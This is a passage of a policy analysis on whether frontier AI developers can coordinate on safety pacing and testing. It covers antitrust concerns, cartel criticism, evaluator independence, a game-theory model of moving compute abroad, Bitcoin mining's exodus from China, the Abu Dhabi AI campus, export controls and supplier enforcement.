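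A good example for the critics is the 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of having conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to solve a public problem, but the government said they had agreed to share patents and to introduce new equipment only on common dates, so that no company would gain by moving first. They settled without admitting guilt. If the accusation was true, an agreement on how to adopt a safety measure delayed it. AI developers that may act only together could likewise lose their reason to produce a better safeguard than their rivals.

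The critics' best argument is that Congress should decide whether a slowdown is worth the harm to customers and, if it is, can require one. The companies would then need no agreement with one another, and the rule would also bind those that refused to cooperate. Amodei agrees that regulation would work better. He and the critics differ over what to do until Congress acts, and the answer depends on how soon the danger arrives. If his estimate of six to twelve months is right, a statute could come too late. A waiver might not come much sooner, because it could also require a statute unless section 708 proved sufficient.

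A temporary exemption would meet some of the objections on both sides if it covered only specified limits, a public official attended the meetings, and the companies did not discuss prices. Amodei already accepts part of this, having written that it would help if the government could "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Townhall reads the line as an admission that the discussions would otherwise be illegal. A cautious lawyer would also advise seeking the government's involvement, whatever the companies' motives.

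### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

The essay drew a week of criticism, much of it accusing Anthropic of using safety to keep competitors out. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel and wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reported. Il Foglio calls the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepted evaluators and then asked governments to make everyone else do the same.

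Townhall also makes the familiar complaint that the fixed cost of an audit is hardest on start-ups, and would rather hold companies liable for the harm their products do. Liability rises with the damage, but a start-up can lose only what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it least when the damage is greatest.

The usual reply to the complaint about fixed costs is that the rules would apply to very few companies. Axios reports that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want to regulate only the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A start-up that can afford to train one can probably afford to have it tested. This reply holds as long as the threshold stays high, which is another reason not to let the founders control it.

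The complaint combines two different harms, the expense of evaluation and rules that open developers cannot meet. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to the plan, but also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit in the previous year. A $20 million audit would take 0.03 per cent of that. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would threaten Meta more, because nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded. Such a rule might be justified because the danger is real, but it would hurt open developers even if the evaluation were free.

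The evaluators may also lack independence. The American Conservative describes personal and financial ties between Anthropic and the funders of METR, the group Amodei named as an evaluator, but also reports METR's claim that it takes no money from AI companies. It adds that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns so much from one client has reason to keep that client satisfied. The standards authority could choose the evaluators and pay them from members' fees, but this would help only if the same client did not control the authority.

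Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slowdown is currently in the lead. Whether a slowdown would benefit that company depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading company, A, has a model that scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival B has one that scores 90, and both improve by 10 points a month. If an agreement halves the speed of both, A stays 10 points ahead, and B needs two months instead of one to reach A's present level. If the agreement stops everyone at 110 until safety research catches up, A has to stop after one month and B draws level after two.

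A ceiling on capability therefore takes away the leader's advantage, which a limit on speed would preserve. Amodei has proposed limits that could work either way. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a ceiling might take that advantage from whichever company was ahead. His support for a ceiling that stopped Anthropic first would be much better evidence of his motives than support for a common speed limit.

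The authority's fee schedule may reveal as much about its purpose as its voting rule does, since founders who wanted lower risk would be willing to help pay for smaller developers' tests. Hassabis proposes that industry should provide most of the funding but leaves open how companies would divide it.

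## Moving compute beyond the reach of an agreement

Even if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their standards authority strong powers over members, a member might still train its next model somewhere the rules do not apply. Some coal operators did something similar, paying the union wage at home while mining cheaper coal in West Virginia. The number of developers that would do this depends on the cost of moving and on whether the rules apply to a company, a place or a product.

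### Four forms of exit

A developer can resign from the agreement, rent compute abroad, build its own data centre abroad, or hand the work to an affiliate (a company linked to it by ownership) that never joined.

A private contract can make resignation slow or expensive, for example by requiring a year's notice or keeping a departing company's deposit. But once the company has left, only a law can bind it.

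A contract binds a company wherever it works, so renting or building compute abroad does not necessarily let a member escape the agreement. If members promise to test every model they train, the promise covers a training run in Abu Dhabi as well as one in Texas. The contract fails only if its wording covers only particular sites or if nobody can find out what happens at the foreign one. Statutes, by contrast, are often limited to a country's own territory. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly extended it.

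Affiliates are the hardest to reach by contract. A member can promise that its subsidiaries will comply, since it can give them orders, but it cannot promise the same for its parent company, a sister company under the same parent, or a partner in which it owns a minority share. A law can bind all of them. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions on companies named on certain lists to any company at least half owned by them, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). A company 49 per cent owned by a listed company could still escape the restrictions, and the government suspended the rule two months later, after trade talks with China.

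### When moving pays

Suppose a rule obliges all five developers in the earlier example to adopt the safety standard, but only in their own country. Let *W* be the total number of points by which they cut the risk, and *r* the cost to one developer of moving abroad. If that developer stays, it gains *vW* − *c*. If it moves while the other four still pay, it gains *v*(*W* − *w*) − *r*. It therefore moves if

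*r* < *c* − *vw*

The right-hand side is the cost of complying minus what the developer's own contribution is worth to it.

| Developer | Vote on the standard | Cost of complying (*c*) | Value to itself of its own contribution (*vw*) | Moves if relocation costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | For | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| B | For | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| C | For | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| D | For | 25 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
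| E | Against | 20 | 1 | 19 |

A company's vote is a poor guide to whether it will stay. Four of the five voted for the standard, yet all five would leave if moving cost 10. A voted for it because the 80 it gets from everyone's efforts exceeds its cost of 40, but moving would save A that 40 and lose it only the 24 it gets from its own efforts. D would pay more to escape the standard than E would, even though D voted for it and E voted against.

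If all five moved at a cost of 10, nobody would cut the risk and each would be 10 worse off than with no rule at all. At a cost of 17, A and B would stay and the other three would move. The five would then gain 17 in total, compared with 110 if nobody could move. Above 20.5, nobody would move, so a rule can survive even if moving is possible.

These thresholds depend on the other four continuing to pay. As with resignation, a developer would stay if it expected its departure to end the agreement.

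Other details make leaving more attractive. A developer pays to move only once but pays for compliance repeatedly. If the figures in the table are yearly, a move that costs 60 pays for itself within four years for A and three for D. A developer that leaves may also win customers from those that stay, which would make it willing to pay more to move. It has to move only the work that the rule covers, so it could train its most capable model abroad and use its chips at home to serve customers.

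### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

No government has yet driven AI training abroad with a strict safety rule. The nearest natural experiment is Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle and the winner receives new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their rewards, to estimate where the network's total computing power, or hashrate, is located.

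The Chinese government banned bitcoin mining in June 2021. China's share of the global hashrate had already fallen from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that after the ban, the global hashrate dropped 38 per cent within the month and the mining that pools reported from China fell to zero. The hashrate reached its lowest point on 27 June. It had recovered almost completely by 21 December and set a record in February 2022, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

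| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0% | 0 | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

China's recorded share of the world's mining went from zero in August to 22 per cent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could find or build hidden sites on that scale in a month. It thinks many miners probably carried on in secret, used foreign servers to disguise their location, and switched to Chinese servers when they felt safer. Germany and Ireland also appeared in the data with several per cent, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

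Miners could not fake the fall in the global total, so many machines did stop in June. But some of the recovery attributed to other countries may have come from machines in China that their owners had quietly switched back on. New equipment also contributed. American capacity had already grown by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, and the figures do not separate machines shipped from China from those American companies bought new.

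Kazakhstan was a less reliable refuge than it first seemed. Its mining capacity peaked in October 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to stop temporarily, and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered ones. An AI developer that moves to avoid one government's rules also has to guess how long the next government will leave it alone.

China's ban was much harsher than a safety standard would be. Miners who obeyed it lost all their income in China, so even a very expensive move was worthwhile. AI developers would weigh the expense of moving against only some tests or a delay, so fewer of them would move. Still, the ban shows how quickly an industry can rebuild elsewhere. It may even have made Bitcoin's environmental damage worse, according to research that the Cambridge centre cites.

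### Moving a cluster or moving the files

Mining machines are unusually easy to move. Before the ban, Chinese miners took theirs to Sichuan every rainy season for the cheap hydropower. Rauchs found that during the 2020 season Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 per cent, while the share of Xinjiang, which relies mainly on coal, fell from 55 to 10 per cent. Each machine works on the puzzle by itself, so a hundred of them can start earning in a shed near a small dam as soon as they have electricity and an internet connection.

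The chips in an AI training cluster all work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and work best close together. A developer that moved half of them would have two weaker clusters. The developer would also need elaborate cooling and a large, steady power supply in one place, which are hard to arrange quickly and even harder to hide.

But the developer can leave its chips where they are and rent others abroad. Its code, training data and model weights are files, which it can send to a foreign data centre much faster than a miner can ship a machine. Renting is therefore the quickest form of physical exit, if someone outside the rule's reach has a large cluster available to rent.

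### Power, chips and the Abu Dhabi campus

Projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The queue makes many developers reluctant to give up a working site, but it also encourages them to put their next site abroad, whether or not they want to avoid a safety rule. Once they have foreign capacity for other reasons, moving a particular training run there costs them very little extra.

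The United Arab Emirates has one of the largest data centre plans outside the United States. The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners for $30 billion.

Very little of this capacity is ready. Greg Jasmin of Khazna Data Centers, which is delivering the buildings, said that within about 12 months of the announcement in May 2025 workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and begun installing equipment. He expected to hand over capacity to customers in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May that the first chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction'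 in UAE* (2026). Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gives the capacity due in 2026 as 500 megawatts, but both Jasmin and the ambassador put it at 200, which is 4 per cent of the full plan. In late October The National still described the 200 megawatts as expected, and everything after the first gigawatt as only planned.

The rest of the campus will need new power stations. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and the whole campus would use a quarter as much as the entire country does. A solar and battery project due in 2027 should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, and state-backed companies are building a gas plant of the same size for data centres. The UAE can build faster than the United States partly because state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission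 lines and much of the demand together.

War has made it riskier to move compute to the Gulf. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. By September officials were revising the plan, and the later phases would probably become a network of smaller sites, some underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 told Reuters that work was going ahead as planned, and Reuters' sources also expected the first phase to continue. Spreading the chips out would protect them from missiles but make the campus less useful for large training runs and more expensive to build.

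American export rules do little to stop American developers from moving compute abroad. Since July 2026 the UAE government and approved companies have been able to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not on the list but could apply.

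In November the United States also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned recipients are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rules aim to keep chips away from China. An American developer that wanted to avoid an American safety standard could still build in any of these countries.

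The UAE rule does give the American government some leverage, because G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved only until 6 April 2027. After that, they must apply again unless they have become American companies. The Commerce Department judges applications by national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance. It could also ask whether G42's customers follow a safety standard, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

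### Rules that follow the product

The simplest way to make moving pointless is to regulate the model where the developer sells it. The EU's AI Act does this, regardless of where the developer is based or where it trained the model. A developer that moved its cluster from Ireland to Abu Dhabi would still have to follow the Act to keep its European customers.

To escape the rule, the developer would have to give up its European sales as well as pay to move. Even if moving cost nothing, A would comply if its European profit were more than 16. E would need to make more than 19, and a small company might not have enough European customers for that. So a rule tied to sales is strongest against large developers, which in this example also contribute most to reducing the risk.

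The weakness of enforcing an agreement through market access is that a developer can use a powerful model without selling it. It could spend months using the model to speed up its own research, which is how Amodei expects recursive self-improvement to happen, and release only a weaker version. Testing a finished model also shows little about how quickly the developer trained it or what precautions it took. Market access therefore works well for enforcing tests before release but poorly for enforcing pacing.

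### Chip and cloud suppliers as enforcers

A developer that leaves an agreement still needs chips, and few companies make or rent out the most advanced ones. Suppliers could require every customer that wants a large cluster, including outsiders and affiliates, to show that it follows the safety standard.

The United States already uses suppliers in this way against Chinese companies. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based or ultimately owned in China or certain other places. The rule applies worldwide and covers installed chips if their owner later starts using them for such customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TechCrunch estimated that the limit is equivalent to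 about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer cannot stay below the limit by spreading its work across linked data centres, because their capacity is counted together.

The supplier must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, officials will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Suppliers must also warn buyers that they need official permission to switch to a restricted use later (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

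A law on AI safety could borrow most of this design. The November rule depends mainly on who the customer is, but a supplier enforcing a safety standard would also need to know what the customer does. A cloud company can count the chips a customer uses but cannot easily tell whether the customer has tested its model properly, so it could ask for a certificate from an approved auditor.

Private contracts with the same terms would be weaker. They could not affect chips that customers already own, and they would have little effect on Google, which designs its own chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also compete with some of the developers that rent their chips, so a joint refusal to supply an outsider could break antitrust law, as in *Silver*.

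Suppliers also lose money when they turn a customer away. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and American officials are investigating whether it broke export rules. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, but Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until June 2025, a month after officials asked for its sales records, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). This sequence suggests official pressure mattered more than Nvidia's own checks, though Nvidia may have lacked the information investigators had.

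Even the government's power over rented compute is uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the November rule. If a court struck down the rule, it would also weaken any safety standard based on the same powers.

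### Agreements between host governments

If every government that hosts data centres applied the same safety standard, developers could not avoid it by moving their compute. But each government would be tempted to let the others impose the standard while it attracted their data centres and the investment that comes with them. This is the same free-rider problem that developers face.

Access to chips may overcome that temptation. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American technology. A government that accepted those terms would probably accept a testing rule too, as long as it still needed the chips. The United States would have to ask for such a rule, and so far it has preferred voluntary commitments for its own companies.

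In November 2026 the United States, the UAE, Qatar, Singapore, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. It commits them to protecting AI technology and infrastructure and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The text that The National quotes is about theft, illicit transfers and hostile buyers, and does not cover how developers should test their models. The working groups could take up a common safety standard later. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil did not sign, so developers could still move compute to countries outside a standard agreed by these ten.

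### Developers in China

Critics of any private agreement can point out that Chinese developers do not belong to it. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones may catch up and build the same dangerous models with fewer precautions. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the loose Seoul commitments, but no Chinese developer has joined the later American plans. An American law would not bind companies in China either, so the objection also applies to legislation.

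One reply is that members still reduce the risk from their own models. In the example, A to D gain a total of 95 even though E stays out. But the agreement collapses without A, so this reply holds only while Chinese developers contribute as little to the total risk as E does. The reply fails if, as Polborn assumes, the least restrained developer determines the danger.

Defenders of pacing can also argue that a leader has time to spare. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of their rivals and both advance at the same speed. The Americans could spend six months on safety work and still be two months ahead, but they could not do so again. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown than against tests that take a few weeks.

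Export controls might extend the lead by limiting the chips that Chinese developers can buy or rent, but the United States has both loosened and tightened them. In January 2026 the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China and began judging each case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions in the Federal Register cap sales of a chip to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. In November the government restricted rented compute, but President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action over Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Developers planning a slowdown of several years cannot count on these controls, because they may change with the next trade negotiation.

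That leaves an agreement with the Chinese government, the third step in Amodei's plan. China would also suffer in a worldwide AI disaster, so it has its own reason to reduce the risk, and it can give orders to companies outside any private agreement. The government acted quickly when it banned Bitcoin, but much of the activity continued in secret. To rely on a Chinese promise to restrain AI, the American government would need its own way to check the data centres.
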